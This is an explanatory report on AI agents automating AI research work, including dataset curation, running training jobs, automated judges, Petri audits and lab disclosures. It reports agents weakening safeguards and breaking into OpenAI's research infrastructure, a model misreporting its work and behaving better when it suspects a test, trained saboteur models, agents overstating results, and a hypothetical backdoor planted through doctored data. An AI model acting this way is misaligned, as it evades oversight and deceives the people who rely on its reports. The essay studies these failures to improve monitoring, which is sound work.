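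Legal questions had the opposite problem. Ordinary prompting produced questions so hard that the small model averaged 0.16 and often scored zero. The acceptance rule from the computer science experiment would have accepted most of them, because the large model scored well and far above the small one. Kulikov and colleagues replaced the rule with a judge that assesses, case by case, whether the small model could learn from the question. The agent made thousands of decisions about individual questions, but people noticed that the definition of a good question didn't carry over to law.

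### Testing on data the agents never saw

An agent that sees a test score after every attempt can end up with data that suits that particular test. Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* by keeping some tests out of the search. Their agents, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the scores from the other, "in-loop" tests and used them to pick a winner. The researchers then ran the winner on the held-out tests.

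The agents had four tasks: choosing 384 worked solutions from 3,840 to improve a model's mathematics, doing the same for code, designing the reward for reinforcement learning, and deciding the order of a model's training problems. The baselines were weak: random selection, a reward for correct answers only, and random order.

The agents beat these baselines on the held-out tests in all four jobs when the measure is the share of problems a model solves at least once in several tries. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where the share solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 33.3% (10 problems) to 46.7% (14 problems) in the best of three runs. The share of all answers that were correct rose much less, from 11.2% to 14.9%.

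Held-out testing also suggested that a search can go on for too long. In the mathematics job with three agents planning in parallel, the in-loop score rose from 47.8% to 54.4% in the later part of the search, while the held-out score fell from 46.7% to 41.1%. The fall was fewer than two problems per run, so it could be chance, but agents fitting their data to the visible test would produce the same pattern. The lower held-out score was still well above the 33.3% for random selection.

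The reward designs had a different weakness. The best one from the parallel search raised the share of held-out problems solved at least once from 12.5% to 15.5%, but the share of correct answers fell from 7.6% to 7.2%.

Scores can mislead an agent even when the test questions stay the same. The final test in RSIBench-Data reran the chosen model on the questions used during the search. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 had picked a model that scored 64% on the science questions, compared with 61% for the base model, but the chosen model scored only 52% on the rerun. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to select one that is high partly by chance. The best scores in Curation-Bench are therefore probably a little too high as well, because they come from the same tests the agents were trying to improve on.

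Ding and colleagues also provide the best example of agents building on each other's findings. In the code job, one agent's first strategy suggested that redundancy in the solutions was a problem. The same agent then tried shorter solutions and did worse. A second agent found that a language model's ratings of the solutions didn't help in choosing between them. It then combined these findings by replacing repetitive solutions with less repetitive ones of about the same length, using a mechanical measure of repetition instead of the ratings. This strategy had the highest in-loop score of the run's 15 strategies, and the resulting model solved 32.2% of newer, held-out programming problems, compared with 25.9% for random selection.

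OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 models, so all these experiments probably understate what current agents can do.

### What the labs disclose

The labs publish much less about data than about code. Anthropic reports in detail how much of its code Claude writes, but its summary of the engineering behind a frontier model lists code, infrastructure and overseeing the model, and has no separate heading for data. OpenAI classifies agents' tokens by phase and puts datasets in the same phase as code, Build. Since every category grew in 2026, dataset work presumably did too, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of it there is.

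Even an exact share would be hard to interpret. A script that removes duplicates is both code and dataset work, and a classifier could reasonably label it as either. Synthetic data could be missing from the count, because once someone has written a program that prompts a model for a million examples, running it needn't involve a coding agent. Growth in Build could therefore mean that agents choose much of OpenAI's data, or that they write scripts for people who have already chosen it.

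The most concrete account favours the second reading. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026), a promotional article, describes how Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher whose work includes dataset curation, asked Codex for a website for exploring a large training dataset. He had it in about an hour, and OpenAI says it would normally have taken weeks. The website showed a pattern in the data clearly enough that his team moved from asking whether the pattern existed to asking how to train on it. Codex built the website, while people interpreted the pattern and decided what to do about it.

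That was in January, and agents may have more influence now. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Those insights could equally concern data, the network's design or the training method. The report's success rates, which cover August to mid-October, don't make this clear either. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models, but dataset work could fall inside or outside that range.

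AI tools were already producing training material in bulk by mid-2025, as the thousand reinforcement learning environments in the workshop report by Toner and colleagues show. Meta's research paper Autodata describes a method in full but doesn't show that the company trains its products this way. Labs have an obvious reason to be vague, since a competitor could copy a good data recipe from a description.

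### Why bad data is hard to notice

A bad data filter usually takes longer to detect than broken code, which often crashes or fails a test within minutes. The filter runs without errors and produces a dataset of the right size and format, so the damage shows up only when somebody trains a model on it.

In a separate experiment, Meng and colleagues had an agent based on Kimi K2.6 try to make Kimi K2.6 better at fixing software bugs. The agent turned 1,500 recorded bug fixes into training conversations and began a training run, which stopped two thirds of the way through without a score. After a shorter run on the same data, the model scored 8%, compared with 33% for the original. The agent then found that its conversion script had dropped the messages containing the output of each command, so the model had been learning to issue commands and carry on without seeing the results.

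The agent fixed the fault, changed the data and raised the score to 21%. It then tried training on a single example for one step at a negligible learning rate, which should have left the model almost unchanged. This scored 22%. On 100 tasks, luck could explain part of the difference from 33%, but a fault unrelated to the data, for example in how the system ran trained models, may also have caused the low scores that the agent had been blaming on its datasets.

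That case was easy by the standards of a frontier lab because it involved one dataset, a score to compare against, and a loss of 25 points. In a large pretraining run, a filter is one of many choices, and its effect may be a fraction of a point on the lab's tests. For example, a filter that removes pages with spelling mistakes would also remove a lot of writing by people using their second language, and mathematics and coding tests would probably never reveal it. Kang and colleagues warn that agents may remove underrepresented examples or optimise for narrow tests in this way.

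More experiments would catch more of these errors, but they are slow. Even with the small models that Ding and colleagues used, running experiments and waiting for results took 57–69% of the time spent on each line of research. Results from small models also don't always hold for large ones, so some errors might not appear until the expensive run on a large model.

The easier safeguard is for a person to look at the data. Kang and colleagues recommend considering any agent-curated dataset for human or automated review, and Ding and colleagues have a human researcher decide whether to adopt a strategy. But reviewers can read only a sample. If 300 of 40,000 invoice queries were doctored, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 47% of the time, and a reviewer who found one would still have to realise it was wrong.

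## Launching, watching and repairing training runs

Starting a training run may take a single command. Most of the work is in choosing the settings beforehand and keeping the chips working together for the days or weeks that follow.

### What it takes to run a training job

An engineer first writes a configuration file, which sets the size of the network, the data mixture, the number of examples per step, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and how the work is divided among the chips. She usually copies a configuration that worked and changes a few values. Then she requests chips from the cluster's scheduler, a program that shares them out among users, and waits until enough are free. When the job starts, every machine loads the same software and checks its connections to the others. She watches the first few hundred steps closely, because many wrong settings show up there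 as a loss that doesn't fall or a job that runs far too slowly.

Once a run starts, hardware failure is a constant worry. The chips normally exchange results at every step, so one broken chip can stop them all. If a run uses 10,000 chips and each fails once in five years on average, a chip will fail about every 4.4 hours, or more than 160 times a month. After each failure, the job restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since.

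Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a failure. Let s be the minutes it takes to save, T the minutes between saves and M the average minutes between failures. The run loses about s/T of its time to saving and T/(2M) to repeated work, because the average failure comes halfway between two saves. The total loss is smallest when T = √(2sM). With one-minute saves and the failure rate above (M = 263), the engineer should save about every 23 minutes, and the run loses about 9% of its time. Saving every three hours would lose roughly a third.

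An ordinary script can detect a dead machine, replace it and restart the job without an AI agent. But this doesn't help when the fault isn't in the machine. If a corrupted file crashes the job at step 41,200, the job will crash there again each time the script restarts it from step 41,000. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips cost $20,000 an hour, so an unnoticed six-hour stall wastes $120,000.

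The hardest decisions often come when nothing has crashed. Suppose the loss falls slowly to 1.95 and then jumps to 2.60. The engineer can wait to see whether it recovers, lower the learning rate, or go back to a checkpoint from before the jump and skip the data that seemed to cause it. Going back a day wastes $480,000 of computing. Lowering the learning rate too far might produce a slightly worse model, and the engineer would probably never find out, because nobody will pay to repeat the run for comparison.

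| Step | Mostly routine | Needs judgement on an expensive run |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the configuration | Adapting one that worked; checking it for contradictions | Choosing a value that nobody has tried at this scale |
| Reserving chips | Submitting the request and waiting | Deciding whose project has to wait |
| Starting the job | Loading software; replacing machines that fail a health check | Deciding whether the first steps look good enough to continue |
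| Watching | Comparing loss and speed with set limits | Deciding whether an odd curve within the limits matters |
| Diagnosing a fault | Reading logs; testing one suspect at a time | Deciding when to stop looking and work around it |
| Restarting | Loading the last checkpoint on working chips | Deciding how far back to go and what to change |

### Two repairs at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that Claude traced the crashing training jobs to a debugging flag by testing one environment setting at a time. Such flags usually make a program check or record more than normal. Anthropic's account is the most detailed public description of an agent diagnosing this kind of fault. The company counts the repair among the most open-ended tasks it gives Claude, those without a clear specification.

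Claude's method, a patient search that needed little insight, helps explain why this took two hours instead of the expected two to three days. If 40 settings could be at fault after an upgrade and each test takes three minutes, testing them all takes two hours. A person could run the same tests, but would have to look up what each setting does and would probably do other work while waiting for results.

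The fault was also unusually well suited to such a search. A crash is unambiguous, so Claude could tell at once whether a change had helped. With so many jobs affected, it could try things on one job without endangering anything important. These must have been mostly small jobs, since no lab has the chips for tens of thousands of large ones. An engineer who finds the loss drifting slightly upwards in the third week of a frontier run has an unclear signal and only one copy of the run to experiment on.

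The other case comes from Anthropic's September measurements. According to The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This is close to "leading" on Epoch AI's scale, because Claude did all the technical work and the engineer only had to make that decision.

The engineer who approves the repair could catch a mistake if she reads the change and understands why the pipeline broke. If she sees only that the tests passed, she is relying on Claude's own tests of its repair.

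Stopping to ask matters because an agent can get a job running again in ways its owner wouldn't want. If a job keeps halting because a safety monitor flags the model's behaviour, an agent told only to keep the job running might treat loosening the monitor as a fix. EconoTimes reports an at least loosely similar case at OpenAI, where, according to the company's incident report of 20 October, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

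### A model that helped with its own training

By early 2026, OpenAI was using agents on the training run of a commercial model. Its February product announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), describes the model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". The team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results.

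A model can help repair its own training run because the run produces a series of checkpoints, and an early one may already be a competent agent. If the checkpoint from the second week can read logs and edit code, engineers can ask it to investigate a fault in the third week. It then helps repair the process that produces later checkpoints, without changing its own weights.

According to the announcement, researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the run and to track patterns over the course of training. Codex also analysed the quality of the model's interactions, proposed fixes, and built applications that let people see how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier ones. At least the last two tasks still require a person to accept the proposed fixes and interpret what the applications show. This probably counts as "collaboration" on Epoch AI's scale, though Codex may have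 led some tasks.

The announcement leaves out how many faults Codex found, how many of its fixes people accepted, and how often it raised a false alarm, and it was written to sell the model. It is good evidence that agents took part in such a run, but weak evidence of how much the run depended on them.

### How often agents succeed at watching a run

In November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents succeeded at different research activities without human intervention. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code.

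Both categories are narrower than they may sound. "Monitoring training runs for problems" is only one part of run launching, and leaves out writing the configuration, starting the job and repairing it. Inference means running a trained model to get its output, and serving means doing that quickly for many users at once.

The 25% counts only tasks that agents completed without intervention. The summary of Udinmwen's article says that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", but some of those may be tasks that an agent finished after a person corrected it once. Even with that correction, the agent may have saved a researcher most of a day.

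Task length might explain part of the large gap between 79% and 25%. EconoTimes reports that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Checking on a run may take a person ten minutes, while writing inference code may take days. Comparing the two activities at the same task length would show how much harder inference code is.

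Inference code is probably harder for agents than monitoring a run. A run produces logs in a familiar format, and most of its problems have happened before, whereas inference code has to run fast on particular chips without changing the model's answers. Mistakes in it may show up only under heavy load. Agents' weakness at inference code probably affects training too. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate all its practice attempts, so inference code runs inside the training job, where slow or slightly wrong code can delay or spoil the run.

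The 79% doesn't measure how many faults the agents catch. If a run has a real problem on one night in ten, an agent that always reported no problem, without reading the logs, would be right on 90% of nights. A lab would want to know both the share of real faults that agents notice and the share of alarms that are false. These should be separate because missing a fault can waste a night's computing on thousands of chips, while a false alarm wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time.

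Some mistakes may also go undetected. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. EconoTimes says the company updated its method for the November comparison by task length, so the details may have changed. Any such method is likely to count a task as a success, or exclude it, if neither the agent nor anyone else noticed the mistake.

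Even taken at face value, a 79% success rate isn't high enough for an engineer to leave a training run to an agent for a month. If each night's watch is one task and the nights are independent, she would get through a week without stepping in only 19% of the time, and through 30 nights less than 0.1% of the time. But she would have to step in on only about six of those 30 nights, where she once might have had to check the run every night. With five such runs, she would deal with about one problem a night. One person could therefore cover work that used to need a rota, as long as the agents reliably detect when they need her help.

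### Fewer questions to colleagues

As OpenAI's agents took on more monitoring and technical help during 2026, researchers turned to colleagues less often, both at office hours and in a main internal support channel. OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Its staff report that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure.

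Agents are the most natural explanation, since the decline coincided with growing use of them for this purpose. Researchers may instead be sending more private messages, which a count of channel posts would miss, or the infrastructure may have become more reliable. The count also includes only posts that start a thread. If agents now answer the easy questions, the channel might have half as many threads with twice as many replies in each, and the support team would be as busy as before. One team was able to stop holding office hours and work on other improvements to its systems, which suggests that at least some labour was saved.

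A shared channel can also reveal faults that no single user could identify. When ten people report the same crash within an hour, the support team knows something is wrong with the cluster. If ten agents each find a way around the crash for their own user, the fault may go unfixed for weeks. A lab could avoid this by having its agents keep a shared log of every fault they handle, which another agent could search for patterns.

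### More experiments, up to a point

Researchers can launch more runs when each launch takes less of their time. OpenAI's number of experiments per active experimenter reached its record in August 2026, while some of the company's most important training was severely restricted. This measure counts a twenty-minute test on eight chips the same as a week-long run on a thousand, so researchers who couldn't train one model could still add to it by running many small experiments on others. It also excludes anyone who ran no experiments, so the average would rise if occasional experimenters stopped.

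The growth may not have continued. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that in OpenAI's November charts experiments per researcher had almost levelled out, while the use of agents had risen by about 900% since July. This is a pseudonymous reader's impression of a chart, but one would expect this pattern if researchers are running out of chips.

A researcher with 1,000 chip-hours a day can run 20 experiments of 50 chip-hours each. If an agent prepares 200 configurations overnight, she can run them all that day only by making each experiment a tenth of the size, and results from such small runs may not carry over to large models. Once the agent can prepare 20 experiments a day, faster launching doesn't help her much, and the agent is more useful for choosing which 20 to run. OpenAI similarly notes that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

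### Who starts the main run

Most of the evidence so far concerns small and medium-sized experiments, which last from minutes to days and use a small part of the cluster. They are cheap to repeat, so a lab loses little by letting an agent start them within a researcher's quota. In a main frontier run, the lab commits a large part of its chips for weeks to a model it hopes to release. An agent may be just as able to type the command for a main run, but a mistake there could cost thousands of times as much.

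OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up a system, which includes the decision to begin a main training run. Once they approve it, an agent could write the configuration, wait for the chips and launch the job. A person could also launch the job with a configuration that she barely understands. In its accounts from February and September, OpenAI doesn't say which of these is closer to its practice, or whether an agent may stop a main run or go back to an earlier checkpoint without asking. The February announcement shows that agents monitored and debugged the run for a released model, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that run included pretraining, the most expensive part, or only post-training.

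Anthropic counts overseeing model training as engineering, and says that in engineering people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. That description would fit both an agent with wide freedom to keep a run healthy and one that has to ask before touching anything expensive. Outsiders may not learn the details soon, since labs treat them as secrets that could help competitors. METR found that some redactions in its assessment of Anthropic were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

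OpenAI has let an agent control a lot of hardware where mistakes are easy to undo. During the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, the model adjusted the size of the clusters serving users as traffic rose and fell. If it added too few chips, users would wait a little longer until it added more. In the middle of a frontier training run, however, a bad decision may only become apparent weeks later.

A main run is also difficult to start in secret, whoever launches it, because it takes chips from other projects and the people running those projects will ask why. A small post-training run doesn't attract that attention, and it can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in an existing model. The engineer with 300 doctored invoice queries would need only an ordinary quota and an agent that launches ordinary jobs. For this kind of misuse, the small runs that agents already handle therefore probably matter more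 than who starts the main run.

### How restrictions changed OpenAI's runs in July and August 2026

People can also control which runs go ahead by restricting the systems the runs depend on. OpenAI did this after discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that supplies containers, the sealed-off software environments where a model can run code while it practises in reinforcement learning. It later restored the service with tighter rules. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Research as a whole didn't stop. Some jobs resumed under stronger controls, while others stayed paused. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI used most of the computing power still going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, its most advanced, to test the new safety and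 security measures.

OpenAI restricted Astra further on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities as defined in the company's safety rules. Researchers could then run it only in more secure environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by another 59.2%, while those for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the rise offset about 85% of the fall.

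These percentages also imply the rough size of each share. If the chips the other models gained (a 17.2% rise) equal 85% of the chips Astra lost (a 59.2% fall), the other models started with about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra (0.85 × 0.592 ÷ 0.172). Setting the original total at 100 gives the following split.

| Reinforcement learning on | Before 7 August | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25 | 10 |
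| Other models | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

The rule therefore cut Astra's share from about a quarter to about a tenth and left hardly any chips idle. Researchers told OpenAI that they had found other uses for the computing power, and the company concludes that chips freed by a restriction will naturally go to other research. Agents may have made the switch easier, since adapting a configuration from one model to another is routine work that they do well, but the figures can't show this. The figures cover only the reinforcement learning jobs that OpenAI analysed, not pretraining.

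The restrictions applied regardless of who had launched a job. While the container service was down, a researcher couldn't train a model that needed it, even with agents that could write, start and repair any number of runs. Such restrictions work only if agents can't get around them, and OpenAI had imposed these because its agents had just broken into the infrastructure that enforces them.

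## Testing models and judging the results

An evaluation starts with a question about a model, such as how well it handles dates. Someone writes test tasks, runs the model on them, scores the answers, reads some of the transcripts (the full records of what the model wrote and did) and draws a conclusion.

Agents do much more of some of these jobs than of others. Scripts ran tests automatically long before agents existed, so agents mostly help run tests by writing and repairing the scripts. Models do a large part of the scoring of free-text answers, and often the first reading of the transcripts. People may describe a test situation in a few sentences and leave an agent to build the full test. People still draw most of the conclusions, and agents make some of their clearest mistakes at that step.

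### How an automated judge works

Chen, Wen and Kirchner use three kinds of scorer in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The simplest applies a rule, such as comparing the answer with a key. The second is a judge, a language model that grades a free-form answer. The third grades the transcript of a whole multi-turn exchange.

To use a model as a judge, a researcher gives it the task, the transcript and a rubric that defines each score. A rubric for honesty in coding might give 1 to an agent that reported every failed test and 10 to one that deleted the tests and claimed success. The judge typically writes some reasoning and a score, and a script collects the scores. One of Anthropic's audits had 2,300 transcripts, and a person who spent ten minutes on each would need almost ten working weeks.

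To check a judge, a lab can have people rate a sample of the transcripts without seeing the judge's scores. In this invented example, the people and the judge have rated the same 200 transcripts.

| | People: bad | People: fine |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: bad | 14 | 10 |
| Judge: fine | 6 | 170 |

The judge and people agree on 184 of the 200 transcripts, or 92%, but a judge that passed everything would agree with people on 180. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall rates of "bad" but assigned that label at random. Here e is 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804, so kappa is 0.59, compared with zero for a judge that passes everything. The table also shows that the judge missed six of the 20 bad transcripts and that ten of the 24 it flagged were not bad.

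Human ratings can also be wrong. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) describes skimming transcripts that an automated grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The model's account of its work was so plausible that the grader seemed to peralice to have a bug, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Adjusting the grader to match that first impression would have made it worse.

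### Petri: one model tests another

Many kinds of bad behaviour only appear over a long exchange, so a fixed list of questions won't reveal them. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that tests for such behaviour using three models: an auditor, a target and a judge.

A researcher writes seed instructions, a short description of what to investigate. The auditor makes a plan and talks to the target as its user. It can write the target's standing instructions, invent tools and make up their results. It can also write the opening words of a reply for the target to continue, or go back to an earlier point and try something else. When the conversation ends, the judge scores it on scales such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

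To do this by hand, researchers have to create the fictional company, its emails and its documents, run the model, read everything and add up the results. Petri automates all of these steps, while people come up with the hypothesis and choose the scenarios. According to Anthropic, testing a new hypothesis takes only minutes of hands-on effort.

This makes it practical to vary a test one factor at a time. In one series, the target model worked for a fictional organisation and came across evidence of wrongdoing during a routine task. Some models tried to report it to outsiders, more often when their instructions gave them a lot of freedom and when the organisation's leaders were complicit. Some tried even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, a case that a researcher writing each scenario by hand might never have tested. These attempts suggest that the models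 were partly following the pattern of a familiar story.

Petri's first public test covered 14 models with 111 seeds, which Anthropic acknowledged were too few to explore many unusual situations. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would regard its results as neutral. Meridian's version, *Inspect Petri*, now includes more than 170 seeds. The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

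More seeds won't help much against a behaviour nobody thought to look for. The query-writing model that leaves out one company's invoices when a certain phrase appears would probably pass this kind of audit, because the auditor would have to come across the phrase by luck.

### Audits in recent system cards

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessments, which test whether a model behaves as intended, for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios and scored roughly 30 kinds of behaviour, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary. People wrote the scenarios by hand, so they still did much of the test design even though the audit was heavily automated.

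Some of the most prominent statements in the cards depend on these scores. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on the automated audit, and describes Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. These comparisons rely on one set of scenarios and one judge. The scores don't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the scenarios are deliberately provocative.

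Claude also comments on the conclusions. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment", and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar section on the company's risk assessment. Such a review can point out gaps in an argument with little effort, but it is much less useful as an independent opinion because the reviewer belongs to the model family being assessed.

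### What an audit report can leave out

Anthropic has tested whether its audit would catch a model that sabotages work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and used two harmless versions for comparison. They ran the audit with its usual settings, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which versions were saboteurs then had two hours to identify them. He classified all five correctly and was more than 97% confident about each saboteur.

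The automated report alone exposed only one of the three. The judge's scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when the system combined thousands of them into averages and an overall summary. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 and the others average 2, the overall average is 2.08, and ordinary variation between models can easily hide a difference of 0.08. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

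The experiment was harder than a normal audit in one respect, because even the harmless versions behaved erratically. Treutlein and colleagues say that the scores alone would have been enough to tell all three saboteurs from a normal released model. But the experiment was easier in another respect, because the saboteurs made no attempt to hide. The result is good evidence that an audit plus a few hours of human reading catches careless sabotage, but it offers little evidence about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

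### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the figures in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then rated from 1 to 10 how far the model was treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness was connected to something the model chose to do. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

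A small outside experiment suggests that the effect could be large. peralice gave Fable 5.2, a version of the same model, a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern is general, though, an audit that looks like a test would make a model seem better behaved than it is.

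One remedy is to make the test more realistic, which an add-on to Petri's third version does by running the target with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. A more capable auditor might also write more convincing fake emails, but the target would also be getting better at spotting them.

### Automated code review

Anthropic also uses Claude to judge code. An automated reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. Anthropic ran the reviewer retrospectively and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users.

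A third is better than it may sound, because these bugs had all got past the engineers who wrote the code and whatever tests and reviews the company had at the time. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged. A reviewer that objected to half of all changes could catch plenty of bugs, but engineers would soon stop reading its comments. The result also concerns a public website, where people usually notice serious bugs, whereas a mistake in training code can slightly lower a model's quality without causing anything people would call an incident.

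The retrospective test may also be too optimistic about the code that Anthropic writes now. In the test, Claude reviewed work by human engineers, whose blind spots presumably differ from its own. Claude now writes most of the code as well. If 10% of changes contain a bug and a reviewer independently misses 20% of the bugs, 2% of changes go through with a bug. If half of the bugs come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, and it misses all of those and 20% of the rest, the figure is 6%. This increase occurs even if the reviewer has no bias towards its own work.

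### Models that grade their own work

Several of the labs' most important figures come from AI judges supplied by the same company that sells the agent. At Anthropic, a Claude judge decides whether Claude Code sessions succeeded without corrections, and the success rate it measured on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026. Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads also uses some ratings by Claude. OpenAI used an AI classifier to rate its own agents.

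A judge whose accuracy changes does more damage than one that is consistently inaccurate. If agents succeed at 60% of tasks, and a judge passes 95% of the successes and 20% of the failures, the reported success rate is 65%. If next year's agents succeed just as often, but their failures look more convincing and the judge passes half of them, the reported rate rises to 77% with no real improvement. Trends are especially vulnerable because training a model against a judge can lead it to write answers that the judge passes even when they are wrong.

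Another problem is self-preference, where a judge scores its own output higher than equally good output from elsewhere. Anthropic tested one form of this for Mythos Preview by telling judges that Claude had written a transcript and seeing whether the score went up. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the label raised scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when the judge was Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6. The older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

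This is reassuring about the label, but even without one, a judge may prefer an answer whose style, assumptions or order of argument match what it would have produced itself. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more advanced models were no less prone to self-preference, and sometimes more. Both results could be right if newer models have learned to ignore labels but still prefer answers that resemble their own.

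In a test of research decisions, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, asked Claude models for the next step, and had a separate Claude choose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The judge chose Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. To check for bias, Anthropic also repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge then chose the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

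So the judge doesn't automatically prefer Claude. However, it could also see how each session had turned out. In the first set, the researcher's choice had led nowhere and nobody had tried the model's alternative, so hindsight alone would push the judge towards the model. In the second, the researcher's choice had worked, so hindsight would push it towards the researcher. A judge with a moderate preference for Claude could therefore still pass this check. A more convincing test would be to ask experienced researchers to rate the same pairs without knowing who had suggested what, then compare their choices with the judge's.

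Researchers can depend less on the judge. Chen and colleagues had agents train small models to avoid failures such as deception, and scored the results on several tests that used different sources and framings. The agents never saw the test questions. They also didn't know about a further test, whose data the operating system blocked them from accessing. The researchers used Petri as a final check, and didn't use its scores to choose the method they were testing. However, people had chosen and validated the tests beforehand, and the approach only works for failures that somebody already knows how to measure.

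Anthropic concludes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model is far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and says that external testing produced consistent findings. Outside testing is more persuasive than another Claude judge reaching the same conclusion, particularly when the testers choose their own tasks.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

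Epoch AI used human graders instead of automated judges when it tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt, with no human help. The graders applied the rubric they would use for a colleague's work.

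The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. A task counts as ready to automate at 100%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

The second round, in November, included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. A model can average that much and still fail every task. If a rubric has 20 items and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time.

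Epoch AI set this strict standard itself, and few people work under these conditions, since a new employee can ask questions and revise a draft. In analysing a data centre, two Claude models did meet the lower standard that Epoch AI expects of a contractor. Before publishing the first round, Epoch AI had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Fable's average apparently rose from 65% to 82% in a month, so models could soon meet the employee standard on some tasks, although the last few items on a rubric may be the hardest.

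The most relevant failures for evaluation came in the research tasks. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who read a few of the failed transcripts would have seen that the models had run out of tokens. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that, in a related test of AI research, agents that fell well short of a human result also tended to claim otherwise.

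Hong's November test also found that models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the main findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. This preference is a serious problem whenever an agent checks its own evaluation. The agent will often choose its own analysis over a colleague's, and a second copy of the same model may well agree. Using a judge from another developer should reduce this bias, but it won't remove mistakes that most models share.

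Labs can turn some of this judgement into rules. For example, an evaluation script could stop without reporting a score when more than 2% of runs return nothing, which would have prevented the token-budget mistake. An agent could write such a rule in a minute, but somebody has to think of it, usually after the mistake has happened once.

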